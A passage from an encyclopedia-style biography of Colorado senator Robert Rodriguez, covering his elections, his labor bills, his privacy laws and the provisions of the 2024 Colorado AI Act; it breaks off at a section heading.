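# Robert Rodriguez: Colorado Senate Majority Leader and Sponsor of the Colorado AI Act

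## Winning a Senate seat and becoming majority leader

Robert Rodriguez is a Democratic politician from Denver who has served in the Colorado Senate since January 2019 and as its majority leader since September 2023. Outside Colorado he is known mostly for sponsoring the Colorado AI Act, a 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which means unlawful unequal treatment of or impact on a protected group that results from the use of an automated system. Congress had passed no general law on AI at the time, and Colorado was the first state to enact a broad one covering decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing, so companies outside the state took an interest in his views. In 2026 Rodriguez sponsored a narrower law that replaced the act before it took effect. He had also sponsored the Colorado Privacy Act, the state's 2021 consumer privacy law.

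Rodriguez came to the Senate from the insurance business, a family reentry organization and the Denver Democratic Party.

### How a bill becomes law in Colorado

Colorado's legislature, the General Assembly, has a 35-member Senate and a 65-member House of Representatives. The regular session opens in January and lasts 120 days, so a bill that has not passed both chambers by early May fails for the year. A bill's prime sponsor introduces it, negotiates its text and takes responsibility for getting it through a chamber. Committees hear the bill first and can kill it by voting to "postpone indefinitely". If both chambers pass the bill, the governor can sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature.

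The Colorado General Assembly's *Senator Robert Rodriguez* page lists 13 bills with Rodriguez as prime sponsor in 2026. Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed 11 of them, including the law replacing the Colorado AI Act and measures on retail theft, homemade food and the transfer of pets. Polis vetoed a bill on benefits for firefighters, and a Senate committee indefinitely postponed one on workers' health and safety.

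Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 24 senators and 44 representatives. Democrats held 23 Senate seats when Rodriguez became majority leader. They were still one seat short in each chamber going into the November 2026 election, when they won enough seats (Sealover, 2026, *Democrats capture supermajorities — and then some — in Colorado Legislature*). Throughout Rodriguez's time as majority leader, then, Democrats could not override Polis without Republican votes, so a sponsor had good reason to find out before the final vote what the governor would accept.

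The governor can also call lawmakers back for a special session, limited to the subjects the governor names. Lawmakers considered the AI law in one such session in August 2025.

According to the Colorado General Assembly's *TERM LIMIT INFORMATION FOR MEMBERS OF THE COLORADO STATE SENATE*, the state constitution limits senators to two consecutive four-year terms. Terms count as consecutive unless they are at least four years apart, so a senator who has served two can return after a four-year break. This limit opened the seat Rodriguez won in 2018 and is also why he is leaving.

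### From the mailroom to the party

Rodriguez was born in New Mexico and moved to Colorado when he was four. According to his caucus biography, Colorado Senate Democrats' *Robert Rodriguez*, he grew up in a politically active, working-class family, graduated from Northglenn High School and worked his way up from the mailroom of a Denver insurance agency to a senior position. Ballotpedia's *Robert Rodriguez (Colorado)* gives a similar account, in which he started in a file room and became a senior analyst.

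He then became director of business management at Independence House, a network of facilities that help people with criminal convictions return to society. His father, Mannie Rodriguez, had founded it about four decades before the 2018 campaign. Colorado Politics' *House Speaker Crisanta Duran endorses Democrat Robert Rodriguez in Senate District 32* identifies Mannie Rodriguez as an officer of the state Democratic Party and a former Democratic national committeeman for Colorado. Robert Rodriguez served as vice chair of the Denver Democrats.

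These connections mattered when Irene Aguilar, the physician who held Senate District 32 in south and southwest Denver, reached her term limit. Aguilar endorsed Rodriguez, as did Crisanta Duran, the speaker of the House, and Lucia Guzman, then the leader of the Senate Democrats. Duran said she had known him for over ten years as a volunteer for progressive causes. Westword's *Where the Bernie-Crats At?* (2018) also lists Congressman Ed Perlmutter and former US senator Ken Salazar as endorsers. James Coleman, then a state representative, was another early endorser and spoke up for him again five years later.

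### The 2018 primary

Five Democrats were in the race when Duran made her endorsement. By June 2018, three were left: Rodriguez, entrepreneur Zach Neumann, and Hazel Gibson, an audiologist and first-time candidate who ran on affordable housing, universal health care, and sustainable energy.

The contest was expensive for a state primary. According to Colorado Politics' *PRIMARY PREVIEW* (2018), Rodriguez had raised $133,500, Neumann $132,350 and Gibson about $25,300. Rodriguez had contributed about $70,000 himself, more than half of his total at that point. Neumann had received more than 1,000 donations, but only about a quarter came from Denver and about 700 from outside Colorado.

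Colorado Public Radio's *Progressive Candidates Emerge Victorious In Denver's Legislative Primaries* repeated a report that Neumann had "accepted" around $220,000 from insurance, realtor and education interests, and suggested that campaign finance may have decided the race. Aguilar said she was "disgusted" by the dark money in it. "Accepted" is probably the wrong word, because the sum is far larger than everything Neumann's campaign had reported raising two weeks earlier. A summary on Colorado Politics' topic page *robert rodriguez* also describes Neumann as the biggest beneficiary of independent expenditure committees, which spend on a candidate's behalf without giving the campaign the money. Westword's details are consistent with this. It reported one $4,000 contribution from a medical insurance lobby, and tens of thousands of dollars' worth of mailers from a malpractice insurer and realtor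 groups. It is hard to know whether any of this changed votes.

Rodriguez ran as a progressive with the support of the party's leaders. Colorado Public Radio reported that he planned to push for full-day kindergarten and pre-kindergarten, and that he had backed Amendment 69, the failed 2016 ballot measure for a state-run health system that Aguilar had championed. He seems to have developed his interest in AI law after taking office. Technology does not come up in Colorado Public Radio's account of his platform, Westword's profile of the race or the Colorado Politics preview. Neumann, whom Colorado Public Radio described as a former tech entrepreneur, was closer to being the technology candidate in the primary. Even the positions from Rodriguez's 2022 campaign collected by the voter guide BallotReady include free long-acting birth control, health care for LGBTQ residents and substance abuse.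 His caucus biography now lists "personal privacy" first among his priorities, but that text dates from his time as majority leader, after he had passed a privacy law.

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Robert Rodriguez (D)* gives the official figures for all four of Rodriguez's elections, and Ballotpedia's *Colorado State Senate District 32* lists his opponents.

| Election | Rodriguez | Opponents |
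|---|---|---|
| Democratic primary, June 26, 2018 | 10,636 (39.8%) | Zach Neumann 8,616 (32.3%); Hazel Gibson 7,458 (27.9%) |
| General election, November 6, 2018 | 53,307 (72.0%) | Mark Calonder, Republican, 17,294 (23.4%); Peter Smith, independent, 3,446 (4.7%) |
| Democratic primary, June 28, 2022 | 18,346 (100%) | None |
| General election, November 8, 2022 | 44,619 (76.0%) | Dean Flanders, Republican, 14,089 (24.0%) |

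The Democratic primary, shown in the first line of the table, was the only close race and the real contest for the seat. In June 2018 the district had more than 42,000 active Democratic voters, 15,382 Republicans and 34,437 people registered with neither party. Aguilar had won there with 70.1% in 2012 and 64.3% in 2014. A Republican would have needed nearly all of the unaffiliated voters to win, and many of them vote for Democrats. The primary electorate was slightly larger than in earlier years because 2018 was the first time unaffiliated voters could take part in Colorado's party primaries without joining a party, according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado state legislative Democratic primaries, 2018*. Even so, only 26,710 people voted in the Democratic primary. Three in five of them chose someone other than Rodriguez, but Colorado has no runoff, so he won with a lead of 2,020 votes.

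After that he never had a hard race. According to Ballotpedia, his campaign raised $207,659 for the 2018 election and $51,555 for 2022, and it spent less than a third of the 2022 money. Voters in his own district could later put very little pressure on him over AI.

### Committees and the leadership ladder

Democrats won control of the Senate in the same election in which Rodriguez won his seat, so he spent his whole Senate career in the majority. He became chair of the Business, Labor and Technology Committee, which handles the two subjects that make up most of his record, and then assistant majority leader. He held both posts in 2023. He has also been vice chair of the Judiciary Committee and chair of the Legislative Audit Committee. The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy lists him as a member of the Joint Technology Committee and as chair of the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force,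 a post he took after the AI law passed.

The position of majority leader opened in August 2023, when Dominick Moreno announced his resignation from the legislature to work for Denver's new mayor, Mike Johnston. The majority leader ranks second in the Senate, after the Senate president. According to The Colorado Sun, the majority leader decides who sits on Senate committees and manages the daily calendar.

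The majority leader's choice of committee members strongly affects which bills reach the floor, because a single moderate can defeat a bill in a committee where Democrats have a one-vote margin. Control of the calendar matters most in the last weeks of the 120-day session, when a bill that waits too long for debate runs out of time. The majority leader also sets the caucus's priorities with the Senate president, but has only one vote and no control over the House or the governor.

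Committee seats were in dispute that summer. *In sometimes-raucous meeting, Colorado Senate Democrats select new leaders* reports that some progressive Democrats wanted to reassign moderates such as Dylan Roberts and Kyle Mullica, who had cast deciding votes against several bills that year, including one to let cities adopt rent control. The article appeared in The Sum and Substance, a site owned by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce that covers the legislature from a business perspective.

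### The vote of September 8, 2023

The 23 Senate Democrats met in public at the Capitol but voted by secret ballot. Janet Buckner of Aurora, the caucus chair, had been the favorite, a compromise between the two wings. Instead of running, Buckner nominated Rachel Zenzinger of Arvada, a moderate who chaired the powerful Joint Budget Committee and had one of the more pro-business records in the caucus. Faith Winter, a favorite of the progressives, had also planned to run. Winter nominated Rodriguez. (The Sum and Substance credits the nomination to James Coleman, who gave a speech for him, but Rodriguez himself named Winter.)

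Rodriguez won, but the caucus did not announce the count. The Sum and Substance reported that people believed the vote was close. He then nominated Winter for assistant majority leader, the job he had just left.

This sequence surprised some senators. Mullica and Jeff Bridges asked for a delay so that candidates could talk to members one by one, but Buckner ruled that the voting would go ahead that day. Zenzinger nominated Rhonda Fields of Aurora to run against Winter. Fields, who had not expected the nomination, objected in a speech to what had just happened, citing "prior agreements" that undermined voting and telling the caucus that "we need a leader who will play by the rules". Winter defeated Fields in the vote.

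Rodriguez denied that there had been a deal. "Sen. Winter nominated me and she asked if I would support her," he told reporters, and "that's how it rolled out." But several Senate Democrats told The Colorado Sun that Winter and Rodriguez had themselves described an agreement under which he would become majority leader and she assistant majority leader. They gave the paper evidence to support their account.

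The senators' account is more believable. Several people gave it, with evidence, and Rodriguez conceded most of it: she nominated him, she asked for his support, and he gave it. He mainly disputed the word "deal". Whether the arrangement was wrong is a separate question. Candidates for leadership posts often trade support, and because the ballot was secret, neither of them could guarantee anyone else's vote. Fields complained that it was unfair to colleagues who had not known the field of candidates was settled, and the request for a delay suggests that others agreed.

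The result was only partly a win for the left over the center. Winter's backing made Rodriguez the progressives' candidate against Zenzinger, and The Sum and Substance called him an outspoken labor advocate. But it also reported that he had at times been a key vote for business interests, had written the 2021 privacy law with Paul Lundeen, by then the Republican leader in the Senate, and had a reputation for hearing out all sides. Coleman similarly said in his speech that Rodriguez got everybody to the table. When reporters asked whether he would shake up the committees, he put off answering.

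### Second term as leader and departure

According to both news reports on the 2023 vote, Rodriguez was in line to become Senate president when Steve Fenberg left that post at the start of 2025, but the post went to Coleman. Rodriguez remained majority leader for the General Assembly that began that January, with Lisa Cutter as his new assistant and Dylan Roberts as caucus chair, according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Democrats Announce New Caucus Leadership*. He therefore still controlled committee seats and the calendar during the two years in which the legislature fought over, delayed and replaced his AI law.

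Term limits barred Rodriguez from running again in 2026. His term ends on January 12, 2027, eleven days after the replacement AI law is due to take effect. Before the June 2026 primary, Ballotpedia listed only one Democrat for District 32, Emily Sirota, a state representative from Denver. She had won her House primary in 2018 on the same night Rodriguez won his Senate primary. The Colorado Sun (2026) noted that she was also leaving her seat because of term limits.

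Senate Democrats chose Rodriguez's successor as majority leader on November 5, 2026, two days after the election that gave them 24 seats. They picked Roberts over Mike Weissman, who had urged the caucus to "meet the moment". In *House Democrats swing to the left in choosing new speaker, majority leader*, Sealover (2026) described Roberts as a centrist. Three years earlier, progressives had wanted Rodriguez, then the new majority leader, to take Roberts off his committees, whose members Roberts will now choose.

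## Carrying labor and workplace bills

Outside technology, most of Rodriguez's bills have been about work, covering injuries, pay, dismissals and unions. He usually took the workers' side, but in 2026 he led a bill on farm overtime that unions opposed. He was a prime sponsor of every bill in this table except House Bill 26-1005, which he co-sponsored.

| Bill | Subject | How it ended (Senate vote first) |
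|---|---|---|
| SB 21-197 | Injured workers' choice of doctor | Passed the Senate; a House committee killed it 12–0 |
| SB 23-098 | Gig drivers' pay information and dismissals | The Senate Finance Committee killed it on May 2, 2023 |
| SB 24-232 | Public employees' workplace rights | Passed the House 46–17; Polis signed it on June 7, 2024 |
| SB 25-005 | Union security | Passed 22–12 and 43–22; Polis vetoed it on May 16, 2025 |
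| HB 26-1005 | Union security | Polis vetoed it on May 29, 2026 |
| SB 26-121 | Farmworker overtime | Passed 19–16 and 33–32; Polis signed it on May 4, 2026 |
| SB 26-160 | Protective equipment and meatpackers | Passed 25–9 and 42–22; Polis signed it on June 3, 2026 |
| SB 26-184 | Firefighters' cancer benefits | Passed 22–13 and 42–23; Polis vetoed it on June 3, 2026 |

### Injured workers and gig drivers

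Workers' compensation covers medical care and lost wages for people hurt on the job. In 2021 a Colorado employer or its insurer had to offer an injured worker a list of at least four doctors or clinics, typically within 30 miles and not all under the same corporate ownership. Senate Bill 21-197 would have let the worker see any provider accredited by the state's Division of Workers' Compensation, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado Senate Passes Bill to Expand Workers' Comp Physician Choice*. Rodriguez told a Senate committee that letting injured workers choose their own doctor was good practice.

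Insurers and employers worried about the cost. The bill gave workers six months to designate a doctor, and Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2021), the legislature's nonpartisan analysts, expected this to raise costs significantly at the insurer Pinnacol Assurance because workers could switch doctors during that time, stay off work longer and perhaps end up in litigation. In *SB21-197 Workers' Compensation Physician*, Brough (2021), the president of the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, told the House committee that the existing system came out of years of compromise between employers, employees, lawyers and unions, and that the bill "did not involve any stakeholder outreach". This criticism contrasts with colleagues' later praise of Rodriguez for getting everybody to the table. The committee postponed the bill indefinitely, with no votes in its favor. Four years later, the Colorado General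 Assembly's *House Bill 25-1300* (2025) changed how injured workers choose a doctor, but Rodriguez was not among its sponsors.

He prepared more concessions for his 2023 bill on gig work, bringing six amendments to its first hearing. Senate Bill 23-098 would have made companies such as Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart tell drivers and customers what each trip cost and how much of the money went to the driver. It would also have had the state labor department enforce rules against unwarranted dismissals. Towards Justice, a nonprofit law firm, testified for the bill at that hearing, which a drivers' group, Colorado Independent Drivers United, also attended. TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed the bill.

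The business committee, which Rodriguez then chaired, approved the bill 5–3, but it died in the Senate Finance Committee a week before the session ended. Some critics said it was unclear how the bill would achieve its stated purpose, according to The Sum and Substance's *Gig-worker transparency bill runs out of gas* (2023).

Rodriguez tried again in 2024 with Senator Kevin Priola, and their narrower bill became law. It covers ride-hailing companies but not delivery firms such as DoorDash. Colorado Senate Democrats said it gives drivers information about tasks and earnings, helps riders decide how much to tip, and provides "a basic level of transparency" about how companies deactivate drivers and how drivers can appeal. The companies must also report deactivations and appeal results to the state.

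### Public employees

Federal labor law does not cover most state and local government workers. In 2023 Rodriguez sponsored the Protections for Public Workers Act, which gave many of them the right to talk about workplace issues, act together to improve conditions and take part in politics while off duty. It covers employees of cities, counties, school districts, public colleges and the legislature, among others.

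Senate Bill 24-232 revised that act a year later, partly in employers' favor. It clarified that acting together does not include a right to collective bargaining, so a city or school district does not have to recognize a union or negotiate a contract. It also excluded the activities of managers and employees with confidential roles, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-232* (2024).

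Rodriguez introduced the bill on May 3, 2024, and it passed both chambers by May 8. The state labor department and the Colorado Education Association, a teachers' union, testified for it in the Senate Finance Committee, which approved it 7–0. Unions had reason to support the bill because it protected the previous year's gains, even though it ruled out interpreting those gains as including a right to bargain.

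### The Labor Peace Act

Senate Bill 25-005 was a much bigger fight. The Colorado General Assembly's *Worker Protection Collective Bargaining* (2025) lists Rodriguez and Jessie Danielson, a Democrat from Wheat Ridge, as the bill's Senate prime sponsors. They wanted to change the Labor Peace Act, an 82-year-old state law.

In Colorado, as elsewhere, workers form a union by majority vote. The union must then bargain for everyone in the workplace, including people who do not join, so unions argue that everyone should pay toward the cost. An arrangement that requires everyone to pay is called "union security." Only Colorado requires a second election, with 75% in favor, before a union can negotiate for one. The bill would have abolished that election. Business groups answered that a union should need more than a simple majority before it takes 2% of workers' paychecks without their individual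 approval.

The Sum and Substance's *Polis vetoed the Labor Peace Act overhaul. Now what?* describes six months of talks. Business groups offered to drop the second election wherever 66% of workers had backed the union in the first, and to lower the approval threshold to 66% where a second election was still needed. Unions proposed a similar arrangement at 53%. Polis joined the talks in the last weeks of the session, and his suggestions included different standards for small and large businesses. The House held the bill for almost a month. On May 3, four days before the session had to end, the unions declared the talks over, and House Democrats passed the original policy without amendment. The Senate had already rejected every amendment offered on its floor.

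Polis vetoed the bill, as he had said he would. The Colorado Sun quoted him as saying that signing it after that promise would have been "political suicide." He held that workers should have a say in mandatory deductions from their pay, but he also wrote that the Labor Peace Act "can and should be amended" if business and labor agreed. Denver7's *Polis vetoes contentious labor bill that would have reshaped Colorado's unionization laws* reports that he credited the sponsors' "best efforts" to find a deal. Rodriguez and Danielson could have moved toward the business offer without the unions, but Polis wanted both sides to agree, so he probably would not have signed that version either.

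Democrats sent Polis the policy again in 2026 as House Bill 26-1005. Danielson and Iman Jodeh were its prime sponsors in the Senate, and Rodriguez was only a co-sponsor. In *Jared Polis once again vetoes bill*, Paul (2026) called the two bills identical. Both would have abolished the same election, though the final version of the second also required the two sides to bargain in good faith. Its supporters knew that Polis would veto it and wanted to keep the issue alive for the next governor, who might not sign it either. When Polis issued the second veto, neither of the two Democrats running to succeed him had promised to eliminate the election, and an earlier Democratic governor, Bill Ritter, had vetoed a similar bill in 2007.

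### Why a labor advocate raised the overtime threshold

Rodriguez learned about farm overtime from business representatives during the talks on the union bill, according to Tabachnik and Klamann in *When should Colorado farmworkers be entitled to overtime?*. He wanted to act in 2025 but waited at the request of labor groups, which were already fighting a bill to lower some restaurant workers' wages.

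Colorado farmworkers had no right to overtime pay until a 2021 law, which Danielson sponsored and Rodriguez voted for. State regulators then set the overtime threshold at 48 hours a week, or 56 hours during 22 peak weeks for employers with highly seasonal work. In 2026 Danielson proposed lowering the threshold to 40 hours, the standard in most industries, while Rodriguez and Cleave Simpson, the Senate's Republican leader and a farmer, proposed raising it to 60.

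Rodriguez argued that the 2021 rules had hurt the people they were meant to help. He said farmers sell at market prices and cannot pass on the cost of higher wages, so they cut workers' hours to avoid overtime. Workers, he said, then took second jobs or left for states without such rules. In The Denver Gazette's *Colorado Senate committee advances bill increasing overtime threshold for farmworkers*, he called the result "well-intentioned policy with unintended and harmful consequences". He also said he had become a sponsor so that opponents would not label the bill racist, according to The Sum and Substance's *Senate votes to ease agriculture overtime laws; battle now turns to House*.

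The effect on pay depends on whether a farmer currently keeps workers past 48 hours. For a worker earning $20 an hour outside the peak season, a 56-hour week now pays $1,200, because the last eight hours pay $30 each. With a 56-hour threshold, the same week would pay $1,120, so the worker would lose $80. If the farmer currently sends the worker home after 48 hours, the worker earns $960 and would gain $160 by working eight more hours.

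There is some evidence that many farms do limit hours. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Legislature passes bill to raise agricultural worker overtime threshold* cited a 2025 Colorado State University Extension survey, which found that only 9% of agricultural employers regularly paid overtime in the first half of that year. Some employers said they had reduced hours, used fewer workers or moved to products that needed less labor. The 9% figure may understate overtime over a full year because it excludes the late summer and fall harvest, when at least one Palisade fruit grower said he pays it. University of California researchers found in 2023 that California farmworkers worked fewer hours and earned less after an overtime law. But that state's threshold is 40 hours, and a farmworker advocate pointed out that the California research covered crops, not dairies or livestock.

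Jenifer Rodriguez, a lawyer for migrant farmworkers at Colorado Legal Services, said farmers had not produced data to back their claims, and that her clients were glad to have more time with their families while still making a fair wage. Other farmworker advocates warned that injuries rise with longer hours. Danielson and her allies said farmworkers were treated differently because of what they called a racist decision by Congress in 1938 to leave them out of the federal overtime law. Lorena García, a Democratic representative, objected that the promise of higher earnings depended on paying workers less for longer hours.

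These are strong objections to the claim that the bill was good for farmworkers in general. Rodriguez had a reasonable case that it helped workers whose hours farmers had capped, but a much weaker one for those already receiving overtime.

The Senate business committee heard both bills together in March. Danielson chaired it, but Nick Hinrichsen, a Democrat from Pueblo, joined the Republicans to reject her bill and advance Rodriguez's, both by 3–2. "I hate all of it," Hinrichsen said. On the floor, the bill's sponsors lowered the threshold from 60 hours to 56. Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun that this was a small concession to opponents, but that he had not needed it to win votes and thought 56 was the fairest number. Twelve of opponents' amendments then failed, including one for a 40-hour threshold.

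Rodriguez and six other Democrats voted for the bill in the Senate, while the other 16 Democrats voted against their majority leader. Every vote against it in the House also came from a Democrat. The final text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-121*, sets the 56-hour threshold starting January 1, 2027. It exempts range workers such as sheepherders, certain managers and owners' relatives, and raises penalties for farms that repeatedly and willfully withhold wages or misclassify employees.

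### Firefighters and meatpackers

On June 3, 2026, Polis signed one of Rodriguez's worker protection bills and vetoed another. The signed bill, Senate Bill 26-160, forbids employers from deducting the cost of personal protective equipment from wages. It also requires employers with at least 500 meatpacking workers to give those workers reasonable access to restrooms. The bill had passed its Senate committee 5–0.

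The vetoed bill, Senate Bill 26-184, concerned firefighters with cancer. Colorado law presumes that certain cancers come from the job unless the employer or insurer shows that they probably did not. The Colorado General Assembly's *Firefighter Cancer Benefits & Workers' Compensation* (2026) explains that the bill would have added more cancers and required "clear and convincing" evidence to overcome the presumption, a harder test to meet. Rodriguez said that gaps in the law led to denied claims. The firefighters' union supported the bill. Local governments opposed it over its cost, and fire chiefs argued that it would weaken an existing benefits program and treat state firefighters unequally.

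In his veto letter, Polis (2026) said the bill would discourage fire districts from joining that program, the Colorado Firefighter Trust, which is voluntary and pays benefits without proof that a cancer is work-related. He accepted that the trust settles most claims faster than workers' compensation and that some districts have not joined. Firefighters in those districts had the most to gain from the bill. The veto left them with the existing rules, and Polis asked the two sides to keep talking.

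Polis also objected that lawmakers had exempted more than 200 state firefighters "simply to avoid a fiscal note", an official estimate of what the bill would cost the state. The exemption made sense in a year when budget writers were looking for $1.5 billion in cuts. The farm bill's sponsors had made a similar change, removing the need for a new rulemaking that could have cost $39,000. But the firefighter exemption, which kept the bill affordable, gave the governor another reason to reject it. Polis also complained that Rodriguez had left too little time for discussion by introducing the bill only two weeks before the session ended.

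Rodriguez's official biography also lists criminal justice as a priority. His 2026 record on the issue is one law, which creates a retail theft prevention advisory board and a grant program.

### Concessions and vetoes

Most of the concessions Rodriguez accepted concerned whom a bill covered. He left delivery companies out of the 2024 gig law, let the firefighter bill exempt the state, and confirmed that public employers had no duty to bargain with unions. He kept the main purpose of the union security bill even though a veto was coming.

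Committees in chambers that Democrats controlled killed three of the labor bills on which Rodriguez was a prime sponsor: the 2021 and 2023 bills and a 2026 bill on workers' health and safety. Polis vetoed two others, including the most important, Senate Bill 25-005. Every Democrat in the legislature backed that bill, according to The Denver Post's *Gov. Jared Polis vetoes pro-union bill backed by Democratic lawmakers* (2025). Its 43 votes in the House were one short of the number needed to override a veto, and its 22 in the Senate were two short.

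## Moving from data privacy to the Colorado AI Act

Rodriguez had a much easier time with his first big technology bill than with his labor bills. In 2021 the Colorado Privacy Act passed the Senate 35–0 and the House 57–7, and Polis signed it that July. Its prime sponsors were two Democrats, Rodriguez and Representative Monica Duran, and two Republicans, Senator Paul Lundeen and Representative Terri Carver. The Colorado AI Act, which Rodriguez introduced in 2024, used several ideas from the privacy law but had no Republican sponsors and far more opponents.

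### The privacy laws

The Colorado Privacy Act lets people see the personal data a company holds about them, correct or delete it, and get a copy to take elsewhere. They can also opt out of some uses of their data, including profiling for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as whether to offer someone a loan. The privacy law already applied to some of the decisions that Rodriguez later covered in the AI law.

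A company must carry out a data protection assessment, a written review of the risks, for any use of data that poses a heightened risk of harm. Selling data, profiling people and handling sensitive information can all require one. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Protect Personal Data Privacy* (2021), the privacy act applies to organizations that handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers a year, or 25,000 if they also make money from selling data, which leaves out many small firms. Only the attorney general and district attorneys can enforce it, so consumers cannot sue companies for breaking it.

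In 2024 Rodriguez and Lundeen added protections for people under 18 through Senate Bill 24-041, which requires online services to use reasonable care to avoid a heightened risk of harm to minors. A company needs consent, from a parent if the child is under 13, to sell a minor's data, use it for targeted advertising or design its service to significantly extend the time a minor spends there. Companies of any size must comply, but they do not have to verify ages. They may also get a right to cure, which is time to fix an alleged violation before the attorney general can act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Privacy Protections for Children's Online Data* (2024) records no votes against the bill in either chamber. The law took effect on October 1, 2025.

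Rodriguez adapted both laws from other states' bills. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer who appeared with him on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast episode *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), said the 2021 law followed the Washington Privacy Act model, which Virginia had also used. The children's bill followed a 2023 Connecticut law, according to Byte Back's *Colorado Legislature Passes Children's Data Privacy Bill* (2024). The AI bill was also adapted from a Connecticut bill.

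### James Maroney and the multistate group

Colorado was the third state to pass a comprehensive consumer privacy law. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut who had been trying to pass one there, then contacted Rodriguez to ask how he had done it. Connecticut passed its law in 2022. Legislators from other states joined the two men in comparing definitions and mistakes, and the group went on to discuss AI.

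Sources disagree on when that happened. Rodriguez said on the podcast that he thought it was 2022. About 60 legislators, including Rodriguez and Maroney, gave the same year in an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*. But Pluribus News' *Colorado senator defends landmark AI law, open to refinements before 2026* reported in May 2024 that the group had started meeting the previous fall. *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*, also from Pluribus News, reported that Maroney described his plans in May 2023 and that more than 60 lawmakers began meeting that September. Both dates could be right if a few of the privacy legislators were already discussing AI informally before Maroney organized the larger group.

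The group heard from experts in industry, universities and civil society, and held closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff. Maroney chaired its steering committee, which included Rodriguez and Republicans from Alaska, Florida and Texas. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank that gets over 90% of its funding from the private sector, ran the meetings until February 2025, when it withdrew after criticism from opponents of state AI laws. The members wanted common definitions because technology companies had complained about having to follow different privacy laws in different states.

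Maroney developed his AI bill, Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, from the group's discussions and a separate task force in his state. He shared it with Rodriguez and with legislators in Virginia and Vermont. Rodriguez took most of his bill from it, including the basic requirement that companies assess AI systems that make important decisions about people. He said some of the definitions came from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Colorado's definition of an AI system is very close to the European one, and both laws make an exception for systems that perform a "narrow procedural task".

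### Why Rodriguez wanted to regulate AI

Rodriguez thought lawmakers had left social media alone for too long. In Colorado Politics' *Colorado Senate introduces bill aimed at fixing 2024 artificial intelligence* (2025), he said the national group wanted to "get ahead of the game" this time. While the AI bill was pending, he had told reporters, "Every year I think we delay, it gets more ingrained," according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers target AI, social media and online data* (2024).

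He also saw AI as a product like any other. He told Pluribus News that it could do "great and awesome" things, but that whoever builds a product should have some accountability for it. He called the bill "a floor or a chassis", and later said lawmakers could build on it with separate bills for industries such as finance. On the podcast he argued that a state needs a privacy law before it can regulate AI, because people must be able to find out what data a system has used and correct it.

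Rodriguez is concerned with unfair decisions about individuals. *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples: an AI system that failed to assess Black patients accurately and another that downgraded women's résumés. Rodriguez does not appear to have said whether he thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. The open letter he signed mentions "loss of control", but only in a list of the public's worries. It also calls for human oversight of systems that manage critical infrastructure.

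Some opponents doubted that Colorado needed a new law. Kevin Van Winkle, a Republican senator, said that discrimination was already illegal whether a person or a computer did it. That is true, but a rejected job applicant may not know that an employer used AI, and so has little chance of bringing a case. This is a good argument for requiring notices but a weaker one for making every company write assessments. Rodriguez defended the assessments by arguing that companies should look for bias before it hurts anyone.

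He regarded the bill as mild. "It's really asking them to try," he said on the podcast. He also said he hoped lawmakers would eventually "incorporate more liability", so companies that saw the bill as a first step toward tougher rules were right about his intentions.

### What the Colorado AI Act required

Lawmakers replaced the act before any company had to follow it. Under the act, companies would have had to tell people they were dealing with AI when using any AI system intended to interact with consumers, unless this was obvious. Most of the other rules covered only "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one.

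The enacted text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defines a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident gets any of the following, or at what cost and on what terms:

- education
- employment
- financial or lending services
- essential government services
- health care
- housing
- insurance
- legal services

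An AI output was a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could change the outcome. A company could not escape the law just by having a person make the final choice. Tools such as spreadsheets and spam filters were exempt unless they were a substantial factor in a decision.

The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination covered discrimination based on race, sex, age, disability, religion, limited proficiency in English and other protected characteristics. A company could still test its own system for bias, or use AI to increase diversity by widening its pool of applicants.

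The act divided responsibility between developers and deployers. Suppose a software company sells a résumé-screening tool to a Denver hospital with 500 employees. The software company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. Both would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. (Rodriguez has described this as a duty to "do no harm", but reasonable care is a lower standard.)

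The software company would have had to give the hospital a summary of the tool's training data, its known limitations, a description of how the company had evaluated it for performance and bias, and instructions for monitoring it. The company would also have had to publish a statement describing its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If it learned that the tool had probably caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

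The hospital would have needed a risk management policy and an impact assessment, which is a written review of the tool's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. Rodriguez usually calls this a risk assessment. The hospital would have had to repeat the assessment every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change to the tool. It would also have had to check each year that the tool was not discriminating, publish a summary of the systems it used, and report any discrimination it found to the attorney general. It would not have had to file its assessments routinely, but the attorney general could have asked for them.

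Job applicants would have known about the tool before the hospital made its decision. Rejected applicants would then have learned the main reasons, how the tool contributed, and the type and source of the data it used. They could have corrected wrong data and appealed, with a human reviewing the decision if technically feasible.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the policy, the assessments and the public summary. To qualify, they had to use the system as the developer intended, not train it on their own data, and give consumers any suitable assessment the developer had supplied. They still had to use reasonable care, send notices and offer appeals. The act had no such exemption for small developers, so a five-employee startup selling the résumé tool would have had the same duties as a large software company.

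Insurers already following Colorado's rules on algorithms counted as complying with the act. So did banks whose regulators examined them under equivalent AI rules.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A company that met its requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. A company that had broken the rules had an affirmative defense if it could show that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that it otherwise followed a recognized risk management framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

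### Four weeks in the legislature

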